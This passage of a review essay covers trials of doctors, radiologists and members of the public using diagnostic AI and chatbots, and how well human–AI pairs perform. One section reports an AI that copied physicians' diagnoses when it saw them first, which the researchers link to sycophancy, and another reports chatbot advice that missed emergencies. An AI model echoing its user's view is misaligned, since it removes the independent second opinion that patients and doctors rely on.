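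The experiment does not show what the radiologists were thinking. They may have reasoned badly about probabilities, or reasoned correctly from a mistaken idea of how the AI works. More training might help in either case, but the researchers did not test it.

### Why extra information can hurt

An ideal reasoner can always ignore a piece of information, so having it cannot lower their expected accuracy. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, show mathematically why the same is not true of real people. They split the effect of advice into two parts:

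benefit of the advice = value of its new information − cost of misusing it

The value of the new information is what an ideal reasoner would gain from the advice, given everything the doctor already knew. It is never negative. The loss from misuse depends on how far the doctor's decisions are from an ideal reasoner's. If that loss is greater than the value of the information, the doctor would do better without the advice.

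To make the best use of the AI's advice, a doctor would have to know how reliable the AI is, how reliable they are themselves, and how often they and the AI make the same mistakes. Doctors rarely have any way to learn how often their mistakes overlap with the AI's. Amin and colleagues therefore model a doctor who correctly judges how reliable each opinion is but treats the two as independent.

In their model, the truth is a number, and there are many equally useful clues to it. The doctor averages some of the clues and the AI averages others. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the doctor also has. If the doctor has 12 clues, the AI has 12*a*, and what everyone knew beforehand is worth another 12, the expected squared error of a doctor who neglects the overlap is

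1/(2 + *a*) + 2λ*a*/(2 + *a*)²

The first term is the error the doctor would have if the opinions really were independent. The second is the extra error from the overlap, which disappears when λ is zero. The table gives values for an overlap of two-thirds, scaled so that prior knowledge alone gives an error of 1.

| AI's clues (shared with doctor) | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI, ideal reasoning | Doctor with AI, neglecting overlap |
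|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (4) | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.483 | 0.507 |
| 12 (8) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.481 |
| 15 (10) | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.432 | 0.465 |

The ideal reasoner gains from all of these AIs. The doctor who ignores the overlap does worse with the weakest AI than alone, because only two of its six clues are new and the doctor counts the other four twice. With an AI of equal ability, this doctor does better than either would alone. With the strongest AI, the doctor does better than alone but worse than the AI would by itself.

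Amin and colleagues show that when less than half of an AI's clues overlap with the doctor's, any AI helps, even if the doctor neglects the overlap. When more than half overlap, a weak AI makes such a doctor less accurate. With the values in the table, complementarity becomes impossible once the overlap reaches 75%. They also conclude that an AI that keeps improving will eventually do better without the doctor, but this assumes the doctor never learns to allow for the overlap.

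These thresholds don't apply directly to the chest X-ray experiment. The doctor in the model gives the AI full weight, whereas the radiologists gave it about a quarter, and nobody has measured the overlap between the radiologists and CheXpert in the model's terms. The model still suggests that an AI trained to find what radiologists miss could help them more than one that is simply more accurate.

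### One or the other, but rarely both

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. When the AI put the probability of a finding below 20%, it did better alone than radiologists did with its help. When its prediction was uncertain, unassisted radiologists did better than the AI, and showing them the prediction made their readings worse.

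How many cases should go to radiologists depends on the cost of missing a finding compared with the cost of a radiologist's time, which the researchers put at $10 per case. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. If a missed finding costs enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of these they should not see the AI's prediction. Many more cases would go to radiologists who see the prediction if they combined it correctly with their own evidence. Two of the researchers later tested ways of dividing work between people and AI in a fact-checking experiment.

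The calculation treats each finding separately, but a radiologist who has to look at an X-ray for one finding saves little time if the AI has already decided another. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew they were seeing only the cases that were difficult for the AI. The researchers doubt that the conclusion applies to generative AI, which can do more than report a probability.

### Which radiologists gain

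Among the participants, 48% became more accurate with the AI. Chance would produce a similar split if the AI had no effect on anyone, so this figure alone is not evidence that the AI affects radiologists differently. But radiologists did differ in how much weight they gave the AI, which averaged 0.26.

In 2024, Yu, Moehring and colleagues published an analysis in *Nature Medicine* of 140 radiologists from the chest X-ray experiment. As Agarwal and colleagues summarise it, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted how much a radiologist gained or lost from using the AI. This differs from the common expectation that AI helps inexperienced or less accurate doctors most, which the British mammography trial seemed to suggest.

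A weak relationship is still possible. Most participants read only 30 patients' X-rays with the AI and 30 without it, so the estimate of each radiologist's gain is rough. But the result gives a hospital little reason to offer an AI only to its junior radiologists, or to assume that its senior ones won't be misled by bad advice.

How well radiologists know their own ability may matter more. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin, which found that radiologists with more realistic beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from the AI. This fits Bayes' rule, since radiologists need some idea of their own accuracy to weigh the AI's opinion against theirs.

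### A different verdict from each measure

Most of the chest X-ray results combine missed findings and false alarms into one number. A smaller study of children's abdominal X-rays shows how much information this can lose. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, tested an AI that screens for an emergency in which one part of a young child's bowel slides into another. Ultrasound detects the condition reliably, but some hospitals can't offer it at all hours, so the AI is meant to help doctors decide from an X-ray which children need it.

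The test set had 158 children who had also had an ultrasound scan, so the researchers did not need a panel of experts to determine who had the condition. The scans showed that 49 did. Only three readers took part: two trainees in their first and second years, and a children's radiologist with more than ten years' experience. They read the X-rays without the AI and then, six months later, with its score and a map of the areas that had influenced the score.

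| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct decisions, all children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted readers | 49.7% | 77.1% | 69% |
| Assisted readers | 47.6% | 93.0% | 79% |
| AI alone | 81.7% | 81.7% | 82% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two and the number of children in each group. It shows augmentation without complementarity, meaning the readers did better with the AI than without it but did not outperform the AI alone. They improved only in specificity, where they overtook the AI. Their sensitivity remained 34 points below the AI's. They seem to have accepted the AI's help in clearing healthy children but disregarded many of its correct warnings.

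Most of the improvement came from the first-year trainee, whose specificity rose from 55.0% to 92.7%. The other two readers gained about five percentage points each, which could be due to chance. These results fit the idea that beginners benefit most, but one trainee is very little evidence against the analysis of 140 radiologists.

The three assisted readers in Lee and colleagues' study had AUCs of 71.8%, 66.7% and 72.3%, all significantly below the AI's 86.2%. The paper also reports a combined AUC of 79.2% for these readers, which was not significantly different from the AI's. The combined figure makes the readers look closer to the AI than they were individually.

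The AI found 40 of the 49 ill children and raised 20 false alarms. Assisted readers each found about 23 on average and raised about 8 false alarms. Relying on the AI alone would have found about 17 more ill children and led to about 12 more unnecessary ultrasound scans. Since a missed case can be fatal and a scan is harmless, the AI alone looks better for deciding whom to scan.

Whether the assisted readers are more accurate than the AI depends on the share of children who are ill. In the study, 31% had the condition. If fewer than about 25% had been ill, and sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, the assisted readers would have made more correct decisions than the AI while still missing more than half of the ill children.

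## Physicians diagnosing written cases with a chatbot

In the chest X-ray experiment, every radiologist who saw the AI's prediction for a given patient saw the same number, but a chatbot's advice depends on what the physician types. Two physicians with the same patient can get different advice, and one who asks only about a drug's side effects gets no diagnosis. So, unlike those radiologists, a physician can do worse than the chatbot because they never got the advice that produced its score.

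Between late 2023 and early 2025, overlapping groups of researchers, many of them at Stanford University or Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, ran three randomised trials of physicians using GPT-4. Physicians gained little from the chatbot in the first trial, but in the other two they gained more and came close to the score the chatbot achieved alone.

### What the first trial measured

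In late 2023, Goh and colleagues ran a trial with 50 physicians, of whom 26 were attendings (fully trained) and 24 were residents (still training in their specialty). All of them could use their normal references, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half could also use ChatGPT with GPT-4. They had an hour for up to six vignettes (written patient cases giving the history, examination findings and first test results) and finished about five on average.

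The vignettes describe real patients and come from a set that other researchers used in the 1990s to test diagnostic software. They had never been public, so they should not have been in GPT-4's training data. The team left out simple and extremely rare cases, and replaced terms that would give away the diagnosis. For example, "livedo reticularis" became a purple, red, lacy rash.

For each vignette, the physician named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps, such as further tests. Two graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored each answer out of 19. Each of the three diagnoses could earn five points: one for being plausible, up to two for the findings in its favour, and up to two for the findings against it. The final diagnosis and the next steps could earn up to two points each.

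A physician can therefore score well with the wrong final diagnosis, or badly with the right one. The scheme gives more points for reasoning written out in full, which a chatbot can produce in seconds. A physician with about nine minutes per case may leave out an obvious finding because it hardly seems worth typing. Goh and colleagues chose the scheme because they wanted to assess the reasoning as well as the answer.

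Access to GPT-4 raised the physicians' scores by an estimated 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from −4 to 8. A large improvement is unlikely, though a modest one is possible. For the final diagnosis alone, the odds of being at least partly correct were 1.9 times as high with the chatbot, with an interval from 0.9 to 4.0. This difference could be due to chance, or it could be a worthwhile benefit that the trial was too small to confirm.

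### How firm the chatbot's lead is

GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. It scored an estimated 16 points higher than the physicians without it, with a confidence interval of 2 to 30 points. The interval is wide partly because the researchers ran GPT-4 only three times on each of the six vignettes and treated the 18 answers as the work of a single participant, since repeated answers from one model resemble each other.

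Testing for complementarity means comparing GPT-4 alone with the physicians who used it. Goh and colleagues give no confidence interval for this difference. Subtracting the physicians' 2-point gain from GPT-4's 16-point lead over physicians without it leaves about 14 points. If the interval is as wide as the one for the 16-point lead, it runs from about 0 to 28. GPT-4 alone probably did better than the physicians using it, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

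The comparison also depends on who wrote the prompts, the text that a user gives a chatbot. GPT-4 alone scored 92% with a prompt that the researchers had written and refined using established advice on prompting, and that included the vignette and its questions. The physicians had no training in prompting, and 16 of the 25 in the chatbot group normally used such tools less than once a month.

In the formula for the pair's accuracy, *a* should be the accuracy of the advice the doctor sees. If the physicians' own prompts produced worse answers, their *a* was lower than the chatbot's score when the researchers prompted it. Part of the shortfall would then have arisen before the physicians could replace a correct answer with a wrong one or correct a wrong one.

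### Three untested explanations

Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have gained so little because they lacked skill in prompting. They propose training physicians in prompting or building ready-made prompts into clinical software. The physicians may also have used the chatbot like a search engine, asking about one symptom or test without giving it the whole case. Either way, they would have received worse advice than the researchers did.

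The physicians may also have received good advice and kept their first diagnosis anyway. That would be under-reliance, as when radiologists gave little weight to the AI's predictions, and better prompts would do little to fix it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the trial tested neither poor prompting nor attachment to a first diagnosis as an explanation. Transcripts of the physicians' conversations could help separate these explanations by showing how often GPT-4 offered a correct diagnosis that the physician then left out. But Goh and colleagues report only one finding from the transcripts, that all 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had used the chatbot. Physicians who already used chatbots more than once a month gained about 5 points from GPT-4, while the others gained nothing. That fits the prompting explanation, but the interval for the experienced users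 runs from −7 to 16 points, which includes zero.

### Management decisions, where the gap closed

In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested 92 physicians on management, which means deciding whether to treat a patient, test further or wait. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% on five written cases, compared with 35.7% for those without it. After adjustment for differences between cases and physicians, the gain was 6.5 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.2. GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7%, almost the same as the physicians using it.

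For each vignette, a panel of experts drew up a long list of reasonable answers, and few people would write them all down, so the low percentages don't mean that the care would have been poor. In one vignette, a 72-year-old woman has short bursts of atrial fibrillation after an operation. This irregular heart rhythm can lead to a stroke. Of the 23 points available, a physician could earn two for deciding to start a blood thinner, two for considering the patient's preference, and up to three for mentioning any of five other factors.

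The supplement to the 2025 paper includes one of GPT-4's answers to this vignette. The answer makes no clear recommendation about the blood thinner, on the grounds that more information is needed, and leaves out the patient's preference. On a plain reading of the marking scheme, it would lose four points for these omissions, which a physician could easily supply. The answer also refers to the patient's kidney disease, which the vignette doesn't mention. The scheme has no penalty for this error, and the answer would still earn full marks for naming suitable drugs.

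This way of marking is probably one reason the gap closed. When the answer is a list and wrong items lose no marks, a physician can add GPT-4's points to their own and has much less opportunity to lower the score than in a yes-or-no decision. The same scheme should also have made it easy for a physician with GPT-4 to beat GPT-4 alone. In the atrial fibrillation case, a physician could have done so by copying GPT-4's answer and adding the patient's preference. On average the physicians did not beat it, either because they added little of their own or because they left out about as many good points as they added.

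Chatbots also write at length, and longer answers scored higher. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, an earlier version of the paper, that the assisted physicians might have scored better only because they wrote more. When the researchers adjusted for answer length in the published version, the gain fell from 6.5 points to 3.7. This may overcorrect, since an answer that covers more of the relevant considerations is bound to be longer.

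Because wrong answers lost no points, one of the researchers separately rated each response for possible harm, without knowing which group it came from. The ratings were similar in the two groups, and the extent of harm was rated "severe" for 7.7% of responses with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it.

GPT-4's lead over the unassisted physicians was also smaller than in the first trial, at 7.3 points. The interval runs from −0.7 to 15.4, so GPT-4 might not have been better than them. For the assisted physicians compared with GPT-4 alone, the interval runs from 9 points behind to about 7 points ahead. The comparison may slightly favour GPT-4, because the published prompt contains the whole case, whereas the physicians received it in parts and could not go back to change earlier answers.

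The management trial gives some evidence that chatbots can help physicians with diagnosis as well as management. It included questions about diagnosis, and on those the physicians with GPT-4 scored an estimated 12 points higher than those without it. The physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, while those in the first trial spent no more time with the chatbot than without it, so perhaps physicians in the management trial consulted it more thoroughly. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another 2026 review, suggests that the task, the available information, the scoring or the way physicians interacted with the chatbot could explain the trials' different results. Because the trials differ in all these respects, comparing them can't show which one mattered.

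### A system built for two opinions

In the third trial, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026) reused the six vignettes and the 19-point scheme from the first. They adapted GPT-4 for joint diagnosis by writing detailed instructions that applied to every conversation, without retraining the model. Seventy physicians took part between December 2024 and January 2025.

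The physician pastes the entire vignette into the system, which returns five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and seven next steps. The system can then combine its analysis with the physician's in a table that lists each diagnosis, its source (the physician, the AI or both) and a short critique. The physician can ask further questions before submitting a final answer.

The researchers compared two workflows. In the doctor-first group, 43 physicians wrote their own answers using their usual references, pasted them into the system along with the vignette, and then revised or kept their answers. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before writing anything, and the combined table was optional.

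The physicians averaged 75% without the AI, 82% when they answered first, and 85% when the AI went first. The AI alone averaged 87%. The paper's abstract gives 90%, which is close to the AI's median of 89.5%, but the average is the fairer comparison because the physicians' figures are also averages. The assisted physicians scored 2 to 5 points below the AI's average, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The AI clearly improved the physicians' accuracy, but there was no sign that the pair did better than the AI alone.

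| Trial and group | Unassisted physicians | Assisted physicians | AI alone | AI answers scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, ordinary chatbot (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 18 |
| Management, ordinary chatbot (averages) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 25 |
| Diagnosis, adapted system, doctor first (averages) | 75% | 82% | 87% | 30 |
| Diagnosis, adapted system, AI first (averages) | 75% | 85% | 87% | 30 |

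The AI-alone score is easier to interpret here than in the first trial. Everett and colleagues drew the 30 answers at random from those the AI-first physicians had received, so the score measures advice physicians saw. If anything, it is a little low, because the AI did not rank its seven next steps and the graders marked only the first three.

The 75% baseline is less reliable because it comes from the first answers of the doctor-first group, who knew that they would see the AI's opinion next and may have tried less hard, a problem that also affected Freer's study of mammography software. Some of them might also have improved their answers on a second look without AI, but the trial had no control group to test this. Still, 75% is almost the same as the unassisted score in the first trial, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain much of the gain.

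For the doctor-first group, Everett and colleagues looked separately at the four points for the final diagnosis and the next steps, which would most directly affect a patient. After the physicians had seen the AI's analysis, this part of the score rose in 52 cases, by a total of 102 points, and fell in 12, by a total of 13. Physicians who had already committed to an answer were evidently willing to change it, so stubborn attachment to a first diagnosis is a less likely explanation for the first trial's result.

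### Why the third trial went better than the first

Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to the design of their system. They argue that a better model can't be the cause, because GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials. But no group in their trial used ordinary ChatGPT, and physicians in the third trial were also more likely to use generative AI at least weekly (39%, compared with 16% in the first).

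GPT-4 may also have changed. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* reports that GPT-4's results on questions for the British medical licensing exam improved significantly over 18 months, and that OpenAI updates the model without disclosing the changes publicly. The later version could have been easier for a physician to work with despite similar scores on six vignettes.

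Even if the system deserves the credit, the trial doesn't show which part of it helped. At the start of each session, a member of the team demonstrated how to copy the vignette into the AI. That step alone would prevent most bad prompts and stop anyone from using the chatbot merely as a search engine. The AI-first physicians scored at least as well as the others, although they did not have to look at the combined table of agreements and disagreements. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from giving the AI the whole case, and the table may have added little. A trial of the same system with and without the table would settle this.

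### What changed when the AI went first

The AI-first physicians' total score was 3 points higher than the doctor-first physicians' (interval −1.7 to 7.6). The researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, or about a third of a point out of four. This difference was statistically significant, but it was one of several secondary comparisons and needs to be replicated.

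Going first may have made the AI more persuasive. Everett and colleagues suspect that physicians who read an analysis before forming their own anchor on it, meaning that they start from it and don't move far enough away. Staying close to the answer of an AI that averages 87% usually helps, but it does harm when the AI is wrong. This trial did not include deliberately wrong advice, as some later ones did.

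The order also affected the AI. In the doctor-first group, the AI received the physician's answers with the vignette and was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. To see whether it did, the researchers took 29 cases from each group and checked how often the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses. It did so in 48% of cases when the AI had seen the physician's answers, but in only 3% when the same physicians' answers were compared with lists the AI had produced without seeing them. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

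This echo could remove much of the value of a second opinion. Everett and colleagues link it to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which may arise because training rewards answers that people like. But the AI listed five diagnoses, so it could repeat all three of the physician's and still add two of its own. The sample also covered only two of the six vignettes. The AI-alone score came entirely from the AI-first group, so the trial doesn't show whether seeing the physician's answers made the AI less accurate.

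A simple remedy would be for the software to withhold the physician's answers from the AI until the AI has finished its own analysis. The physician would still commit to an answer first, and the two opinions would be independent. Telling the model to ignore text it has already received is evidently a weaker safeguard. The system also failed to follow its instructions in other ways, such as omitting the combined analysis in 10% of the doctor-first cases.

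Going first saved the physicians about a minute per case, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded six doctor-first participants who had not followed the procedure, the difference rose to about a minute and a half and became significant.

### Advice during a consultation

In all three trials, the physicians read facts that somebody else had collected. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), physicians collected the facts themselves. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with language models that played patients from a script. The simulated patients answered only what the physician asked, and refused blood tests and scans that would not be available during an ordinary visit.

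A computer randomly assigned 140 of the 260 consultations to have help from an AI, which transcribed the conversation live and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. At the end, the physician submitted up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, they included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it, a gain of 12.3 points with an interval from 2.7 to 22.6. For the physician's first diagnosis alone, the gain was 9.2 points and could have been due to chance. Consultations took about 11% longer with the AI.

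The gain would probably be smaller in a clinic. The researchers chose difficult cases and barred physicians in both conditions from using outside references, so the AI was the only help available. In the American trials, the unassisted physicians could look things up. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the system.

When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the assisted physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). The system also produced suggestions during the unassisted consultations, but physicians could not see them. When those hidden suggestions were wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). Physicians would therefore have made many of the matching errors anyway. The adjusted difference of 17 points (interval −3 to 37) is a better estimate of the AI's influence than the 57% figure.

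The table gives a fuller comparison, based on the published counts and the assumption that a physician's first diagnosis was correct whenever it matched a correct suggestion from the AI.

| Physician's first diagnosis correct | When the AI's leading suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion hidden from the physician | 47 of 73 (64%) | 14 of 47 (30%) |
| Suggestion visible to the physician | 73 of 89 (82%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |

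Seeing the AI's suggestions seems to have helped physicians when the suggestions were right and hurt them when the suggestions were wrong. The benefit outweighed the harm because the AI was right more often than not. The assisted physicians spoiled 16 of the AI's 89 right answers and repaired 6 of its 51 wrong ones, so they ended with 79 correct first diagnoses, ten fewer than the AI.

That shortfall is only a rough estimate, because the system could mark several diagnoses as highly likely while the physician had only one first choice. Cusacovich and colleagues' own comparison found no significant difference between the assisted physicians and the AI alone, with the physicians' odds of success anywhere from 0.45 to 3.44 times the AI's. The AI also wasn't working entirely alone, since it depended on the questions that the physicians asked. If a physician never asks about a recent long flight,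 for example, the AI misses a clue to a blood clot in the lung.

The AI appeared to help most on the hardest cases and for the weakest physicians, and to make performance slightly worse on the easiest cases. But the researchers defined difficulty and ability by the unassisted results in the same study, so part of the pattern could be the same return towards the average that complicated the results for confident radiologists. They treat the pattern only as a hypothesis.

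### Older models and newer ones

The three American trials used GPT-4, and the system in Madrid used GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Newer models have since replaced these, so the scores for the AI alone are out of date. The findings about physicians' behaviour may be out of date too, because many more physicians now have experience with chatbots.

A newer model may not do well when it receives the facts of a case gradually. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study by researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, who tested 21 general-purpose models in 2025. They gave the models 29 standard cases in stages, and the models often mishandled the diagnostic process. The graders compared the answers with a medical manual rather than with physicians' answers to the same cases, so the results don't show whether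 physicians would have done better.

Repeating the first trial with a current model would show little about how far AI has improved, because GPT-4 already scored 92% on those vignettes and a newer model could gain at most 8 points. Harder cases would leave more room for a difference between the AI alone and the physicians using it.

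## Members of the public asking chatbots about symptoms

Physicians using a chatbot usually know which facts matter and can recognise a plausible diagnosis in the reply, but someone at home with a bad headache may not be able to do either. Surveys cited in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* suggest that about one in six adults uses a chatbot for health information at least once a month.

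Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran a randomised trial of how well chatbots help members of the public who ask about symptoms. *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026, after an earlier version circulated in 2025. The researchers recruited 1,298 people online to represent the adult population of the UK (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, University of Oxford press release). Each participant imagined being the patient in a scenario written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out with friends, or a new mother who feels constantly exhausted and out of breath.

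Each of the ten scenarios described a patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine. Everyone then said what condition might explain the symptoms and where the patient should seek help. A panel of doctors had decided the right level of care in advance.

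The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the chatbots. The table combines results reported in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* with a co-author's account in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the full scenario | 95% | 56% |
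| People using the chatbots | under 35% | about 44% |
| Control group | over 40% | at least as good as with a chatbot |

On the first question, people with a chatbot did worse than people without one, a statistically significant difference. So there was no augmentation, let alone complementarity. By contrast, physicians in the first GPT-4 trial gained little from the chatbot but did not clearly do worse with it.

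The gap is smaller for the level of care, partly because the chatbots were much worse at judging it. Someone who gave the chatbot every detail and followed its advice exactly would still have ended up with the wrong level of care in 44% of cases.

### Where the information went missing

To reach a correct diagnosis, the participant had to tell the chatbot enough for it to suggest a relevant condition, then pick that condition out of the conversation and give it as an answer.

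Both steps often failed. At the first step, Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News that people tend to give information gradually rather than all at once, and partial or irrelevant information easily leads chatbots to make mistakes. At the second step, according to the co-author in Business Standard, the chatbots had frequently mentioned the relevant diagnosis, but participants did not always notice or remember it. The replies also tended to mix good suggestions with poor ones, and participants struggled to tell them apart.

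Neither step has to fail very often to produce a result like this. As an invented example, suppose that participants never find the right condition without the chatbot's help, that the chatbot mentions it in 60% of conversations, and that participants keep it in 60% of those. They would then give the right condition in 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6). Fixing one step would not be enough, because even if participants told the chatbot everything and it always mentioned the right condition, they would still give that condition in only 60% of cases.

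### Two descriptions of one headache

In one scenario, a young man's headache comes from a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed into the space around the brain that can quickly kill. Science News reports that two participants took this scenario to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light.

One participant wrote of having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised getting medical help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested that it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room, advice that could be fatal for a real patient.

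The two messages differ in substance as well as wording. A headache that reaches full strength within moments is a classic sign of this kind of bleed, and only the first participant said the pain came on suddenly. A doctor who heard the second description would probably have asked how quickly it began. The researchers, however, present this as an example of small changes in wording producing very different advice, and Mahdi says nobody knows why the change had such an effect.

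Even with the omission, the chatbot should have recommended urgent care in response to the second description, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis. CNA reports that about half of the mistakes appeared to result from user error, but it seems harsh to blame people without medical training for leaving out a fact they hadn't been told was important.

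### How this differs from overruling good advice

The participant with the "terrible headache" received bad advice, unlike the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, who received the AI's advice intact. People in this position could follow every recommendation and still do much worse than the chatbot does when given the full scenario, so telling them to trust it more would be dangerous.

At the second step, the chatbot offered a right answer and the participant did not use it, which looks more like under-reliance. Some participants did ignore correct diagnoses. But a layperson who reads that a headache could be a migraine, an infection or a bleed may have no basis for choosing among them, whereas a doctor who overrules an AI normally has another diagnosis in mind and some reason for preferring it. More explanation won't necessarily help, since explanations that help clinicians can mislead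 laypeople.

The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight might benefit from learning how accurate it is, while a member of the public needs a chatbot that asks for the missing facts and then makes one clear recommendation.

### Why exams and simulated patients gave no warning

Language models easily pass medical licensing exams, which had encouraged hopes that the public could rely on the models. But an exam question supplies the relevant facts all at once, usually in medical language, so the model never has to identify missing information. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, similarly criticizes most medical benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) for assuming a structured, professional setting, when ordinary users ask vague, open-ended questions over several messages.

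Some developers therefore use simulated patients, in which a second language model is given a scenario and talks to the chatbot as the patient. This tests the chatbot in conversation and is much cheaper than recruiting a thousand people. But the Oxford team found that models that had done well in standard tests without people faltered with human participants. The co-author in Business Standard says that conversations between two models can also make chatbots look better than they are.

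Research outside medicine suggests why chatbots can do better with simulated users than with real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people, who carried out 165 tasks with an AI system, with 31 language models playing the users. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike, and showed little of the frustration or ambiguity of real users, so the AI system succeeded more often with them. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which compares simulated conversations with about 1,000 real ones, also warns that simulation can make chatbots look better than they are.

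*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) finds that language models playing patients reproduce the clinical content fairly faithfully but differ from human performers in conversational style and emotional expression. The human performers were also acting, so real patients may differ from the models even more. Following the script faithfully could itself make the models less realistic if it means they rarely forget to mention important details, such as a headache having come on suddenly.

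This also matters for the Madrid trial, in which language models played the patients and family physicians asked the questions. A trained physician can draw out what a patient leaves unsaid, so using simulated patients probably inflated the AI's results less than it would in a test of patients without a physician's help. Real patients might still have given the AI a less complete conversation to work from.

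### Healthy participants and older models

Ethan Goh, who led the first trial of physicians using GPT-4, told CNA that people may question a chatbot differently about a made-up scenario than about their own health. Someone in pain has more reason to read the reply carefully and ask again. They can also answer follow-up questions that the scenario doesn't cover, such as whether the pain gets worse when they lie down.

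But the scenario also made the task easier, because participants had the important symptoms in writing and could have copied them all into the chatbot. A sick person first has to notice the symptoms and put them into words, perhaps while frightened. Because it is hard to tell which of these effects is larger, the trial's percentages are a poor guide to how often real patients get the right answer. The two ways of losing information probably also occur outside the experiment.

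The other common objection is that the models date from 2024. OpenAI, citing internal data, told CNA that its current models are significantly better at health questions than the one in the trial, which it has since withdrawn. But greater medical knowledge can't solve the problem of identifying conditions, because the old models already scored 95% when given the full scenario, leaving at most five points to gain.

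There was far more room for improvement in choosing the level of care, but independent tests are less encouraging than OpenAI's account. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 45 written cases to 22 ChatGPT models, ten times each, and asked them to choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. The best model got 74% right. Newer models were not better overall, although models designed to reason at length had improved at recognising when people could look after themselves.

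OpenAI has also released ChatGPT Health, a version for health questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on 60 vignettes, with four levels of urgency based on clinical guidelines. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), it recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could safely have managed at home. No member of the public took part, so these errors can't have happened because a user left something out. Both tests suggest that the models themselves are still weak at choosing the level of care, in addition to whatever goes wrong in conversation.

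### Chatbots that conduct the interview

A more promising change is for the chatbot to ask the questions. In *SymptomAI*, Google researchers Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested this by randomly assigning 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app who had real symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini model. One version left the user to lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. Two worked through the questions that medical students learn to ask, such as when the symptom began, how severe it is and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own questions.

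All four interviewing versions produced lists of possible diagnoses that were more accurate than those from the user-led version, by about 28% on average. The correct diagnosis was among the top five in 77.5% of cases when the chatbot asked standard medical questions and 72.1% when it chose its own, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking questions at all therefore seems to matter more than which questions the chatbot asks. People may also accept the delay from extra questions. In interviews for *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), laypeople valued chatbots that sought more context about their health concerns, even when the answer took several more messages to arrive.

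The accuracy figures depend on diagnoses that users said a healthcare provider had given them, and only 1,228 of the 13,917 reported one. Some may have misremembered the diagnosis. Others had lived with a chronic illness for years and could describe it knowledgeably, which would make it easier for the chatbot to identify. These problems affect the overall accuracy more than the comparison between versions, because the researchers assigned users to versions at random.

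Breda and colleagues attribute the drop in the Oxford trial largely to users giving incomplete or misrepresented information, and their interviews address that problem. But they scored only the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what users concluded from it or did next. A user who receives five possible diagnoses still has to decide which to take seriously, and the Oxford participants often failed at this. Better interviewing could therefore raise the chatbot's score much more than it helps the user.

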